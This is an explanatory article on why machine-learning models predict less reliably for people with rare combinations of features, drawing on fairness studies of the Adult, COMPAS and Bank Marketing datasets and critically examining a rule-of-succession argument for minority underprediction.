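# Rare Feature Combinations and Prediction Error in Minority Subgroups

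## What a feature combination is and what unreliable prediction means

A rare feature combination is a set of recorded attributes that few people in a dataset share. Banks, courts and hospitals use machine-learning models that learn from tables of past cases, usually with one row per person, to make predictions about new people, such as whether someone will repay a loan. Because a model learns only from these rows, the quality of a prediction depends on how many of them resemble the new case. Fairness researchers study rare combinations because members of smaller groups have them more often.

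Twenty invented people are enough to introduce the vocabulary. Each row below gathers the people who are alike in sex, age and work.

| Sex | Age | Work | Records | Earn above $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | Under 25 | Office | 1 | 1 |
| Female | Under 25 | Manual | 4 | 1 |
| Female | 25 or over | Office | 3 | 2 |
| Female | 25 or over | Manual | 2 | 1 |
| Male | Under 25 | Office | 4 | 2 |
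| Male | Under 25 | Manual | 1 | 0 |
| Male | 25 or over | Office | 2 | 2 |
| Male | 25 or over | Manual | 3 | 1 |

Sex, age and work are the *features*, the attributes a model may use. High income is the *target*, the yes-or-no outcome it predicts. Each row of the table is a *cell*, made up of all the records that share the same value on every feature. The *target rate* of a group is the share of its members who have the target. It is 50% for the whole table and 25% for women under 25 in manual work.

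Only one woman under 25 in the table works in an office, so she is the only member of her cell. A *subgroup* fixes some features and leaves the others open, and she belongs to six of them: women (10 people, target rate 50%), under-25s (10, 40%), office workers (10, 70%), women under 25 (5, 40%), women in office work (4, 75%) and office workers under 25 (5, 60%). Her own cell has a target rate of 100%, based on one record. The table doesn't show which of these rates would best predict the outcome for the next woman under 25 who works in an office.

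The number of subgroups per person roughly doubles with every added feature, reaching 1,022 with ten features. What counts as a cell also depends on how finely the features are recorded. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) call a cell a "d node" and a subgroup a "v node". Before counting either in a US census dataset, they sort ages into three bands and occupations into three classes. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) lists ages from 17 to 90 and 14 occupations in the raw data, which would divide the same people into far more and far smaller cells.

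### How a model uses similar records

A decision tree splits the records on one feature at a time and stops at end points called leaves. All records in the same leaf get the same prediction. Suppose a tree for the 20 people splits first by work. If it stops there, a new woman under 25 in an office job lands in a leaf with ten office workers and gets an estimate of 70%. If it also splits by age, her leaf has five records and the estimate is 60%. If it then splits by sex, her leaf has only the one record in her cell, and the estimate is 100%. The last step is usually a cut-off, where the model predicts yes if the estimate is above 50%.

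Logistic regression gives each feature value a weight, adds up the weights that apply to a person, and uses an S-shaped curve to turn the sum into a probability. All the women, all the under-25s and all the office workers help to set the weights for our office worker, but her combination has no weight of its own unless the modeller adds one. With no limit on its weights, a logistic regression on the table gives her about 66%. A neural network stacks many weighted sums in layers, so that later sums can respond to particular combinations, and people who produce similar numbers in those layers get similar predictions. O'Neill and Costello (2023), in *Systematic Bias in Sample Inference and its Effect on Machine Learning*, treat all these models as drawing inferences about a new individual from a subset of similar records, not from the whole training set. This is literally true of a decision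 tree but only approximately true of the other two, and the 2023 experiments used only a decision tree.

### Three failures that share the name "bias"

Any of these models can fail for the young office worker, and the literature calls most of these failures bias. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) lists well over a dozen kinds of bias, some of which have little to do with prediction from tabular data. Three failures matter here.

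One kind of unreliability is scatter, which statisticians call variance. If we drew a second set of 20 people, the only young woman in an office might well earn less than the threshold, and the fully grown tree's estimate would move from 100% to 0%. A second kind is directional error, which statisticians call bias, where the estimate misses on the same side in sample after sample. If 90% of such women in the population earned above the threshold and the tree always stopped after splitting by work, it would keep returning something near 70% for them, however many records it got. Reducing scatter often makes directional error worse, because a tree with fewer leaves gives estimates that vary less between samples but distinguishes fewer groups. Third, a model may make more errors, or more damaging ones, for one social group than for another, which is what most people mean when they call a model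 biased.

Two groups can have similar error rates and similar scatter in their predictions, but still differ in how often a given outcome is predicted. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) gives results for sets of 101 logistic regressions on records of criminal defendants in Florida. The error rate was 33.0% for non-white defendants and 33.2% for white defendants, but the models predicted reoffending for 45.3% of the non-white defendants and 30.8% of the white ones. Disagreement among the models was considerable and nearly the same in both groups. A rule that withheld predictions where the models disagreed too much withheld them for 23.2% of non-white defendants and 22.1% of white defendants.

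In findings that predictions are "less reliable" for people with rare combinations, the phrase is best reserved for scatter and directional error. Both describe how far an estimate is from the true rate in the population. They may lead to unequal error between social groups, depending on who has the rare combinations and whether the errors cancel out across a group.

### Three kinds of rarity

It also matters whether the outcome, the group or the combination is rare. A rare outcome can cause errors even when neither the group nor the combination is rare. In *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011), which covers decision trees on 26 datasets, predictions of the rarer outcome were wrong 33.9% of the time on average, compared with 13.8% for predictions of the more common one. In *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021) warn against confusing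 a rare outcome with a small group. Their example of a small group is a 20% minority in a training set of 5,000 people.

The invented table has neither a rare outcome nor a small group. Half the people have the target, and there are ten women and ten men, ten people on each side of 25, and ten in each kind of work. Every pair of values is shared by at least four people, but only one woman under 25 works in an office and only one man under 25 does manual work. In real datasets, these problems are rarely so separate. A high-earning woman in a census file may belong to a small group, have a rare outcome and hold a rare combination of features all at once, which makes it hard to say which of them caused a given error.

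### Underprediction

Directional error for a whole group has a simple measure, which Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning*, define as a ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{number in the group for whom the model predicts the target}}{\text{number in the group who have the target}}$$

When the ratio of the model's positive predictions for a group to the group's actual positive cases is below 1, the model underpredicts for that group. O'Neill and Costello prefer the shortfall, which is one minus the ratio.

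Cunningham and Delany point out that the ratio is independent of accuracy. Five of the ten women in the table have the target. If a model predicts the target for four women, the ratio is 0.8. The model is correct for nine of the ten women if all four predictions are right, but for only five if two are right, and the ratio is 0.8 in both cases. A model that predicted the target for only the five women who don't have it would be wrong about all ten and still have a perfect ratio of 1.

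Something like this happens in the Adult census dataset. O'Neill and Costello report a shortfall of 25% for women and 17% for men, using a random forest (a model that pools the predictions of many trees). *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) found that a standard logistic regression on the same dataset was more accurate for women, at 92.7% against 85% overall. The models differ, but the results are compatible. So few women in the data earn above the threshold that predicting "no" is nearly always correct for them, and a model can be right about most women while missing many of the high earners.

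Blanzeisky and Cunningham note that a model with a ratio of 1 can still be unfair, because a model that reproduces the rates in discriminatory data also scores 1. Whether underprediction hurts people depends on the target. Cunningham and Delany define the positive outcome as the desirable one, such as a job offer or a loan, but then apply the ratio to reoffending, where a missed positive benefits the person.

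### Bias from the data and bias from the algorithm

The ratio compares a model with its data, so it measures only what the algorithm has added. The distinction behind it comes from *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012), which proposed three causes of unfairness. *Prejudice*, in the paper's technical sense, is a statistical dependence between a sensitive feature, such as sex, and the target or the other features. *Negative legacy* is unfair sampling or labelling in the training data. *Underestimation* occurs when an algorithm that would be fair with infinitely many examples produces results more unfair than its training data because those data are finite.

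They illustrate this with a result by Calders and Verwer, again on Adult. In the data, the share of high earners was 19 percentage points higher among men than among women. The gap grew to 34 points in the predictions of a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats the features as independent of one another within each outcome. Removing sex from the features only reduced it to 28. Kamishima and colleagues think the gap widened mainly because classifiers tend to discard infrequent and specific patterns when they generalise, and can discard the records of minorities as a result.

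Kamishima's team measured underestimation as the distance between the model's distribution of outcomes and the sample's, regardless of direction. Cunningham and Delany later narrowed the term to mean that a classifier predicts an infrequent outcome too rarely for a minority group.

For rare combinations, problems in the data and problems in the algorithm are not cleanly separate. One of Kamishima's examples of negative legacy is a bank that has few records of minority applicants because it refused them credit without assessing them. An algorithm may then add errors of its own because this past discrimination left it so few records.

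### Adult, COMPAS and Bank Marketing

Most of the evidence on this subject comes from three public datasets that are also widely used in other research. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 48 studies that used Adult, 30 that used COMPAS and 27 that used Bank Marketing.

| Dataset | Records | Target | Target rate | Less numerous groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | 25% | Women (33%), non-white people (14%) |
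| COMPAS | 7,214 | New arrest within two years | 45% | White people (34%) |
| Bank Marketing | 45,211 | Client takes out a term deposit | 12% | Studied by age and marital status |

Record counts vary between papers because researchers clean the files differently. Dropping incomplete records leaves 45,222 in Adult, and O'Neill and Costello keep 5,388 people from COMPAS. In COMPAS, "minority group" means only the less numerous group in the file, which is white people.

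The Adult dataset comes from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated it to a public repository in 1996 as a test bed for learning algorithms, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). Its age is a weakness, but Ding and colleagues found a worse one in its income threshold of $50,000. In 1994 that income was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women, so the target outcome is much rarer in the groups that fairness researchers want to study. When Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data and moved the threshold between $6,000 and $70,000, both accuracy and the gaps between groups changed substantially. A finding about women in Adult therefore partly reflects the rarity of the outcome, and it cannot on its own show how rare feature combinations affect prediction error.

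COMPAS takes its name from a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica assembled the dataset in 2016 from records in Broward County, Florida. They meant to follow people for two years, but Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the journalists had applied the two-year limit only to people who did not reoffend. This left 998 reoffenders in the file who should have been dropped, and it raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. A deeper problem is that the target records arrests, and police do not arrest everyone who offends, so a model can match the target perfectly and still be wrong about who reoffended. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, argue that the error from using arrests varies with race, because policing differs from place to place, and that the dataset is a poor benchmark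 for this and other reasons.

The Bank Marketing dataset contains the results of a Portuguese bank's telephone campaigns, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bank Marketing* page. It has no column for sex or race. One of its features is the length of the last call. The bank learns this only when the call ends, by which time it also knows the client's answer. The dataset's notes, reproduced on R Documentation's *bank {nlpred}* page, advise leaving this feature out of any realistic model. O'Neill and Costello keep it, in three bands, so their accuracy figures for Bank Marketing do not show how well a bank could choose whom to call.

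## Why most combinations are rare and who has them

The invented table of 20 people has eight cells because each of its three features has two values, and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Each new feature multiplies the number of possible cells by the number of values it can take. Ten features with three values each allow 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 cells, more than the number of people in any of Adult, COMPAS or Bank Marketing, and an eleventh would raise the total to 177,147. Each new record adds only one person, so a modeller who keeps adding features will eventually have more possible cells than people.

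Many of these cells are empty. O'Neill and Costello sorted every feature in the three datasets into categories and counted the cells with at least one record. The number of possible cells is the product of the number of categories in each feature.

| Dataset | Records | Possible cells | Occupied cells | Mean records per occupied cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | 3,456 | 1,376 | 32.9 |
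| COMPAS | 5,388 | 53,784 | 1,485 | 3.6 |
| Bank Marketing | 45,211 | 62,208 | 4,432 | 10.2 |

Most of the possible cells in COMPAS come from a single feature, the description of the criminal charge, which has 83 values. The other seven features together allow only 648 cells.

### A few large cells and many tiny ones

Most of the occupied cells in Adult have fewer than ten records. The mean is 33 because a few very large cells raise it.

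Suppose 45,000 people are described by ten independent yes-or-no features, and 80% of people have the common value of each. The share of people with a given combination is then the product of ten numbers, each either 0.8 or 0.2. Replacing a common value with an uncommon one divides that share by four.

| Uncommon values in the combination | Number of cells | Expected records in each | Share of all people |
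|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4,832 | 10.7% |
| 1 | 10 | 1,208 | 26.8% |
| 2 | 45 | 302 | 30.2% |
| 3 | 120 | 75 | 20.1% |
| 4 | 210 | 19 | 8.8% |
| 5 | 252 | 4.7 | 2.6% |
| 6 or more | 386 | 1.2 or fewer | 0.6% |

Two-thirds of the people fall in just 56 of the 1,024 cells. Most of the cells are rare combinations, with 638 expected to contain fewer than five records each, but together those 638 hold only about 3% of the people.

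Real features are not independent. People under 25 are seldom married, for example, so they are concentrated in some cells and nearly absent from others. Even so, the distribution of cell sizes keeps the same general shape. In their 2023 paper, O'Neill and Costello describe the cell sizes in Adult and COMPAS as roughly following a power law, a distribution in which small cells far outnumber large ones and the largest are many times the size of the typical cell.

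### Who is in the small cells

In Adult, O'Neill and Costello found 37% of non-white people in cells of 25 records or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. They found 75% of white people in cells of 100 or more, compared with 25% of non-white people. Although a non-white person is about four times as likely to be in one of the small cells, roughly 60% of the people in those cells are white, because only about 14% of the people in Adult are non-white.

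This could happen in two different ways. Suppose 100 people are alike on every feature except race, and 14 of them are non-white, the same share as in the whole dataset. Because race is itself a feature, these 14 people form one cell and the 86 white people form another. The same split throughout the dataset gives the smaller group smaller cells, even if its members otherwise look like everyone else.

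Alternatively, members of a minority group may more often have unusual values on other features, such as country of origin or type of work. Few people of any race would then share their combination of features.

Taking race out of the model merges the cells of 14 and 86 into one cell of 100, so the 14 non-white people have as many similar records as the other 86. Unusual values on other features still produce small cells. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020), which concerns methods for finding records that deviate from the rest, similarly argues that even if a database omits ethnicity, gender and religion, other attributes are likely to carry information about them. These methods may therefore still single out minority members more often.

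The Adult figures do not separate these two explanations because O'Neill and Costello kept race as a feature. They kept it partly for realism, arguing that removing such attributes rarely prevents discrimination through related ones. Their figures still allow a rough estimate of the effect of group size alone. A quarter of white people in Adult are in cells of fewer than 100 records. If non-white people had the same mix of other features, a quarter of them would match one of those cells on everything but race. White people outnumber non-white people about six to one, so the matching non-white cells would average at most 16 records. Group size alone would therefore put at least about 25% of non-white people in cells of 25 or fewer.

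That leaves up to 12 of the 37 percentage points unexplained. Unusual attributes may account for them, but group size may too, since a white cell of 150 people would also have a non-white counterpart of about 24. Recounting the cells without using race to define them would show whether non-white people are still more often in small cells.

O'Neill and Costello report that minority groups are concentrated in small cells in all three datasets. White people are the minority in COMPAS. This fits the group-size explanation, which depends only on which group has fewer people in the dataset, but it doesn't rule out the other explanation.

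### A measure of sparsity

To compare whole datasets or groups, O'Neill and Costello proposed a single number in 2023, which they call "exponential spread":

$$ES = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{i}$$

Here $i$ is a cell size and $p_i$ is the share of all records in cells of that size. The invented table has two cells of each size from one to four records, so the shares are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Dividing each share by its cell size gives 0.1 every time, and the sum is 0.4.

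The table also has eight cells and 20 records, and 8/20 is 0.4. This is no coincidence. If $n_i$ cells have size $i$ and the dataset has $N$ records, those cells contain $i \times n_i$ records, so $p_i = i\,n_i/N$. Dividing by $i$ leaves $n_i/N$, and summing over all sizes gives

$$ES = \frac{\text{number of distinct cells}}{\text{number of records}}$$

The measure would be 1 if every person had a unique combination. It is 0.030 for Adult, 0.098 for Bank Marketing and 0.276 for COMPAS.

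The measure is one divided by the mean cell size, so it takes no account of spread and, despite its name, contains nothing exponential. A dataset of 100 people in ten cells of ten scores 0.1. A dataset with nine people alone in their cells and 91 together in one also scores 0.1, although nine people have no match. This is a weakness for Adult, where a few large cells dominate the mean.

The measure is more useful for comparing groups within a dataset. If white and non-white people had the same combinations of other features, but there were six times as many white people, the score for non-white people would be six times as high as the score for white people. O'Neill and Costello designed the measure to predict underprediction, but experiments are needed to show whether sparser groups have more error.

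### Coverage

Database researchers face the same problem because they often work with data that someone else collected and want to know which kinds of people or things it lacks. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) defines the *coverage* of a combination as the number of records that match it. The combination may fix every feature or only some, so the definition applies to both cells and subgroups. A combination is uncovered if its coverage is below a chosen threshold.

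They suggest a threshold of about 30 records as a rule of thumb, and they cite survey-sampling advice to have 20 to 50 for each minor subgroup. Their own evidence for the threshold is weak. When they added records of Hispanic women to a COMPAS training set, accuracy gains slowed at around 40 records, but they tested on only 20 women, so a single prediction changed the measured accuracy by five percentage points.

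A full list of uncovered combinations would be redundant. If a dataset has too few widowed Hispanic people, it also has too few widowed Hispanic women. Asudeh and colleagues therefore list only the broadest gaps, which are the uncovered combinations that become covered when any one of their fixed features is dropped. With a threshold of five people, the invented table has ten uncovered combinations: all eight cells, plus women in office work and men in manual work, which have four people each. Four of the cells fall within those two subgroups and are left out, so the list has six entries.

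They applied this to 6,889 people in COMPAS, using sex, four age bands, four racial categories and seven kinds of marital status. Each value on its own had more than ten records, but with the threshold set at ten, there were still 65 of these broadest gaps, 19 of which involved only two features. One of those 19 was widowed Hispanic people. The dataset had only two, and both had offended more than once.

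Later work has changed both the remedy and what is counted. *Chameleon* (2024) fills the gaps with synthetic records from foundation models (large general-purpose models such as image generators) and tries to add as few as possible. *MedEqualizer* (2025) extends the approach to medical tables. Synthetic records can bring a group up to the threshold, but they are a weak substitute for data on real people when the group's target rate is unknown. For example, a generator trained on records of only two widowed Hispanic defendants has little basis for estimating how often the others reoffend.

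*Mitigating Subgroup Unfairness in Machine Learning Classifiers* (Lin, Gupta and Jagadish, 2024) examines the balance of outcomes in a subgroup rather than its number of records. In its COMPAS example, 1,279 people are aged 25 to 45 and have more than three prior offences. That is too many for a coverage check to flag, but the group has 2.2 positive cases for every negative one, compared with 0.64 in neighbouring groups. The method ignores groups of 30 or fewer, which a coverage check is meant to find, on the grounds that they may have little effect on the results.

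*Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle* (Scarone, 2026) combines the two concerns. Its method adds or deletes real records until every group has nearly the same target rate, while keeping a minimum number of records for each group and outcome to ensure coverage. The minimum matters because deleting records is an easy way to even out the rates. When the method was set to make the final dataset as small as possible without such a minimum, it could cut a credit dataset to 24 records, and accuracy collapsed.

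On the Adult dataset, Scarone's method needed 4,201 new records to bring the rates close together by only adding records, or 1,599 if it could also delete 1,059 high-earning men. That example divides people only by sex and race, which makes four groups, so it is a poor guide to how many records it would take to fill 1,376 cells.

### Collecting more records

More data from the same population enlarges the existing cells. In the example with ten yes-or-no features, going from 45,000 to 450,000 people would raise the expected count in a cell with six uncommon values from about 1 to 12. It would also add about 170 cells that were empty in the smaller dataset, most with only a few records. Raising the expected count to 30 in the rarest cell, where all ten values are uncommon, would require about 293 million records.

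O'Neill and Costello argue on similar grounds that extra sampling soon becomes infeasible, because every combination would have to occur some minimum number of times. They also say that a larger sample in absolute terms would not reduce the resulting bias, which seems too strong. With the features held fixed, sampling ten times as many people would lower their sparsity measure in this example from about 0.018 to 0.002, reducing the problem but not removing it.

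The set of features may also change. *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Elstner and Potthast, 2026) simulates a system that lets people name the facts they think are relevant to their own case. Of 100 newcomers, 79 reported at least one feature that none of the 400 people in the original data had reported. The simulation gave each newcomer 1.5 such features on average, so this result illustrates the difficulty but doesn't measure it. How often real applicants would report new features is unknown.

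Feature combinations can be rare even in data that cover the whole population. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) reports that 57% of the people in the full 2010 US Census were unique in their combination of census block, sex, age in years, race and ethnicity, and 44% were unique on block, age and sex alone. Collecting more data could not have given these people a match. However, blocks are very small, with an average of 29 people in 2010, according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2022), and few prediction models would use so fine a location.

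Collecting selected records costs less than collecting everyone. One new person can fill several gaps at once, and Asudeh and colleagues use this to keep the number of additions low. For COMPAS, they set out to cover every plausible pair of values, and their method identified five kinds of people to look for, including widowed Hispanic people between 20 and 40. Covering combinations of more features quickly becomes unrealistic. In a sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 features and a threshold of 50, there were several thousand gaps even when counting only the broadest ones, and fewer than 40 of these involved only two features.

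Asudeh and colleagues are willing to leave some narrower groups underrepresented. They consider a shortage of married Hispanic men under 20 less harmful than a shortage of Hispanic men. This is reasonable for any one narrow group, but together such groups can contain many people. With the racial breakdown above, about 13% of people in Adult are in cells of 25 or fewer.

### Dropping or coarsening features

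Reducing the number of cells is much easier. Dropping the charge description from COMPAS would leave at most 648 cells and raise the mean cell size from 3.6 to at least 8.3. Using coarser categories has the same effect. Adult has 3,456 possible cells, but with its raw ages and occupations it would have 397,824, nearly nine for every record.

O'Neill and Costello suggest dropping features as easier than extra sampling, but warn of an "information/bias tradeoff". In the invented table, dropping any one of the three features halves the number of cells to four, each with at least four records, and halves the sparsity measure from 0.4 to 0.2. Dropping sex loses little information overall, because half the women and half the men earn above the threshold. Dropping work hides the largest difference in the table, because 70% of office workers earn above the threshold and only 30% of manual workers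 do. The sparsity measure improves equally in both cases, so it cannot be used to choose which feature to drop.

A feature that matters little on average may still matter to a few people. Elstner and Potthast explored this with their 400 simulated people, divided into four groups containing 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of them. The people had up to 570 yes-or-no features. Some were shared across all four groups, some belonged to one group, and many applied to only one or two people. Elstner and Potthast then used logistic regression to predict a yes-or-no outcome as they removed the rarer features.

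| Features kept | Number of features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 539 | 68.8% |
| Those held by at least 2% of people | 236 | 71.7% |
| Those held by at least 10% | 95 | 67.0% |
| Those held by at least 45% | 10 | 51.8% |

Accuracy rose at first and then fell, as expected if the rarest features mostly add noise and the more common ones carry information. But the rise was only 2.9 points, and the reported uncertainty at the best setting is ±4.6 points.

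The smallest group lost more detail than the largest. At the 2% threshold, people in the smallest group kept 70.8% of their features on average, compared with 93.5% in the largest. The simulation guaranteed a gap of this kind by giving each group its own features, so the size of the gap here is not evidence of its size in real data. Despite the greater loss of detail, the model was about as accurate for the smallest group (72.7%) as for the largest (73.4%), but the smallest group had only 22 people, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

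Coarsening can also hide a shortage of evidence from people looking for one. The two widowed Hispanic defendants in COMPAS stand out when the features include marital status and four racial categories. O'Neill and Costello's version of the dataset omits marital status and sorts everyone into Caucasian or non-Caucasian. In that version the two defendants may well be in large cells, but the data still contain no other widowed Hispanic defendants.

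## What can be inferred from a handful of cases

Both of the widowed Hispanic defendants in COMPAS were repeat offenders. Even if the true rate for such people were only 45%, two picked at random would both be repeat offenders about one time in five. The chance difference between a sample's rate and the population's rate is called *sampling error*, and it tends to shrink as the number of records grows.

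### Sampling error by cell size

Suppose 30% of the people with some combination of features have the target, and a decision tree gives them all the most common label among the training records with that combination. Predicting "no" is wrong for 30% of new people with the combination, and no model that uses only these features can do better on average. But if most of those training records happen to have the target, the tree predicts "yes" and is wrong for 70% of new people.

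In a cell of three records, this happens when two or all three have the target:

$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216$$

The tree therefore picks the worse label about 22% of the time, and its expected error is 0.784 × 30% + 0.216 × 70%, or about 39%.

| Records in the cell | Chance of the worse label | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 42.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 38.6% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 36.5% |
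| 9 | 9.9% | 34.0% |
| 25 | 1.7% | 30.7% |
| 300 | Under one in a trillion | 30.0% |

This is the basic reason to expect worse predictions for people with rare combinations of features, even when the data contain no prejudice and the algorithm has no flaw.

The error a small cell adds depends on its true target rate. At a rate of 5%, a cell of three gets the worse label less than 1% of the time. At 45%, it gets the worse label 43% of the time, but predicting "yes" instead of "no" only raises the error from 45% to 55%, so the expected error rises by about 4 points. A rate of 30% is close to the worst case for a cell of three.

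Unlike the label, the estimated rate is unbiased here. Averaged over many samples, the share of records with the target is 30% whether the cell has three records or 300. The estimates vary more in the smaller cell, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points compared with 2.6 in the larger one.

Poor predictions for rare feature combinations barely lower overall accuracy. In the earlier example with ten yes-or-no features, the cells with fewer than five expected records held about 3% of the people. If the true rate were 30% in every cell, tossing a coin for these people would raise the overall error rate by only about 0.6 percentage points.

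### Small disjuncts

Machine-learning researchers were studying this problem by the late 1980s under the name "small disjuncts". A learned set of rules often has the form "yes if A, or if B, or if C", and each alternative is a disjunct, as is each leaf in a decision tree. Holte, Acker and Porter (1989), in *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts*, found that disjuncts covering few training records were much less accurate than larger ones, but they had only two datasets.

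In *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*, Weiss extended the work to 30 datasets and two programs: C4.5, which grows decision trees, and Ripper, which learns sets of rules. For the main results he switched off pruning, the step that removes small leaves, and counted errors on records held out from training. He defined a leaf's size as the number of training records it classified correctly.

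The clearest example is Vote, a dataset of 435 records on which C4.5 had an error rate of 6.9%. Leaves of size 0 to 4 held 5.1% of the correctly classified test cases and 73% of the errors. So the tree misclassified about half of the cases that reached those leaves and only 2% of the others.

The pattern was weaker in the Adult dataset. The smallest leaves, which together held 10% of the correct cases, held 28.7% of the errors. That implies an error rate of about 36% in those leaves and 13% elsewhere. In a few datasets, the errors were spread almost evenly across leaves of all sizes.

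The average error rate of C4.5 across the 30 datasets was 18.4%. Weiss also estimated that it would have been 15.2% if the smallest leaves, covering 10% of the training records, had been as accurate as the rest.

When Weiss increased the training set from 10% to 90% of each dataset, the average error rate fell from 23.4% to 18.4%, but the errors became more concentrated in the small leaves in 27 of the 30 datasets. Adult was one of the three exceptions. His explanation is that more data lets the tree form large, very accurate leaves, so a larger share of the remaining errors is in the small ones.

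Rare outcomes partly explain why errors concentrate in small leaves. If nine records in ten have the common outcome, a leaf labelled at random with the rare one will be wrong 90% of the time, whatever its size, and leaves that predict the rare outcome also tend to be small. To separate the effect of rarity from that of leaf size, Weiss retrained on 26 datasets with equal numbers of each outcome and the same total number of records. His measure of error concentration, which is 0 when errors are spread evenly and 1 when they are all in the smallest leaves, fell from 0.496 to 0.396. Balancing the outcomes therefore removed about a fifth of the concentration.

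Rare outcomes can also cause errors that leaf size doesn't explain. In the Adult results from *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, leaves that predicted high income covered more training records on average than leaves that predicted low income (3.1 against 1.6), but their predictions were wrong far more often (34.3% against 12.6%). The averages are a rough guide, because C4.5 also creates leaves with no records.

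Errors in small leaves reflect more than sampling error. An unpruned tree keeps splitting until each leaf contains a single outcome or it runs out of features, so it splits most where outcomes are mixed. Small leaves therefore contain people whose outcomes are hard to predict as well as people with few matches. Mistakes in the data also create small leaves. When Weiss gave 10% of the Vote training records a random label, more test cases ended up in small leaves and the error rate rose from 6.9% to 9.0%. *Learning with Rare Cases and Small Disjuncts* lists the size of the training set, errors in the features, errors in the outcomes and missing features among the causes of error in small leaves.

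A small leaf also differs from a rare cell, because a leaf depends only on the features tested on the path to it. These studies support the claim that predictions based on few records are less accurate, but they did not break down their errors by sex or race, so they do not show how much of the error falls on minority groups.

### The rule of succession

O'Neill and Costello (2023) argue that inference from small samples is wrong in a consistent direction, and that this explains why models underpredict more for minority groups.

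The sample rate is a weak estimate partly because it ignores sample size. Suppose none of two people in one sample has the target, and none of 20 in another. The sample rate is 0% in both cases, but the larger sample is much stronger evidence that the target is rare. If the true rate were 25%, a sample of two would contain no positive cases 56% of the time, and a sample of 20 only 0.3% of the time.

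To find a better estimate, O'Neill and Costello ran a simulation. In each round, they picked a population rate between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, drew a sample from that population and counted the positive cases. After 10,000 rounds, they grouped the samples by count and averaged the population rates in each group. The average was 0.83 for samples of four in which all four cases were positive, and 0.94 for samples of 16 in which all 16 were positive.

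These averages follow a formula known as the rule of succession. For $K$ positive cases among $N$ records, the estimate is

$$\frac{K+1}{N+2}$$

Bayesian inference gives the same result. It starts with a *prior*, which describes how plausible each possible rate is before seeing any data, and updates it with the records. The usual prior for a rate is a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, $a$ and $b$. After the update, the average rate is $(K+a)/(N+a+b)$. Setting both numbers to 1 gives the *uniform prior*, a flat curve that makes every rate equally plausible, and the formula becomes the rule of succession.

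The rule adds two imaginary people to every cell, one with the target and one without. In the invented table, the cell for young women in office jobs has a single record, a high earner, so its estimate falls from 100% to 67%. Low rates move up. One positive case in four gives 33% instead of 25%, while four in 16, also a rate of 25%, gives 28%. The estimate moves towards 50%, and it moves further when the cell is smaller.

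The paper then applies the rule to an invented sample of 100 people, with 80 in the majority and 20 in the minority. The target rate is 20% in both groups, so 16 majority members and four minority members have the target. Everyone with the target has a feature combination called X, and nobody else does.

For people with X, the rule gives 17/18 = 0.94 in the majority and 5/6 = 0.83 in the minority. O'Neill and Costello multiply these by the 20% of each group who have X, and get predicted target rates of about 19% and 17%. Both are below the true rate of 20%, and the minority's is lower. The groups differ only in size in the data, so O'Neill and Costello conclude that sample size alone produces the underprediction.

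### Problems with the argument

The reported size of the effect is too large because of rounding. The paper gives a fall of 6% for the majority and 25% for the minority. Minority members with the target make up 0.04 of the whole sample, and the paper calculates the 25% fall from a predicted share rounded to 0.03. The unrounded prediction is 0.0333, which gives a fall of 17%.

Rounding also affects the comparison with real data. When O'Neill and Costello repeat the calculation with proportions from Adult, they again report a 25% fall for women, which matches the random forest's shortfall. Without rounding, the calculation gives a fall of 17% for women and 4.5% for men, compared with 25% and 17% for the forest.

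Even the corrected figures depend on the assumed sample of 100. In a cell of N people who all have the target, the rule lowers the estimate by a fraction 1/(N+2), which is one sixth when N is four. The Adult dataset contains nearly 1,800 high-earning women. If they all shared one combination, as the example assumes, the estimate would fall by less than 0.1%. O'Neill and Costello reply that models use small cells, not the whole dataset. That is true of some cells, but the size of the effect then depends on how many people are in them, which cannot be inferred from a sample of 100.

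A more serious problem is that the calculation applies the rule only to people with X and counts everyone without X as a definite "no". The rule would give people without X a small positive probability (1/66 for none in 64 and 1/18 for none in 16), so the result depends on how one counts them.

| Method | Predicted rate, majority | Predicted rate, minority |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for people with X, zero for the rest | 18.9% | 16.7% |
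| Rule for everyone | 20.1% | 21.1% |
| Yes-or-no labels with a 50% cut-off | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The true rate is 20% in every case. If the rule is used for everyone, it slightly overpredicts, and by more for the minority. If the estimates become labels, there is no error, because both 0.94 and 0.83 are above 50%. The underprediction appears only when the calculation mixes probabilities for some people with labels for others.

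The labels are correct because, for any $K$ and $N$, the estimate $(K+1)/(N+2)$ is above one half exactly when $K$ is more than half of $N$. The rule moves estimates towards 50% but never across it, so it cannot change a yes-or-no label at the usual 50% cut-off.

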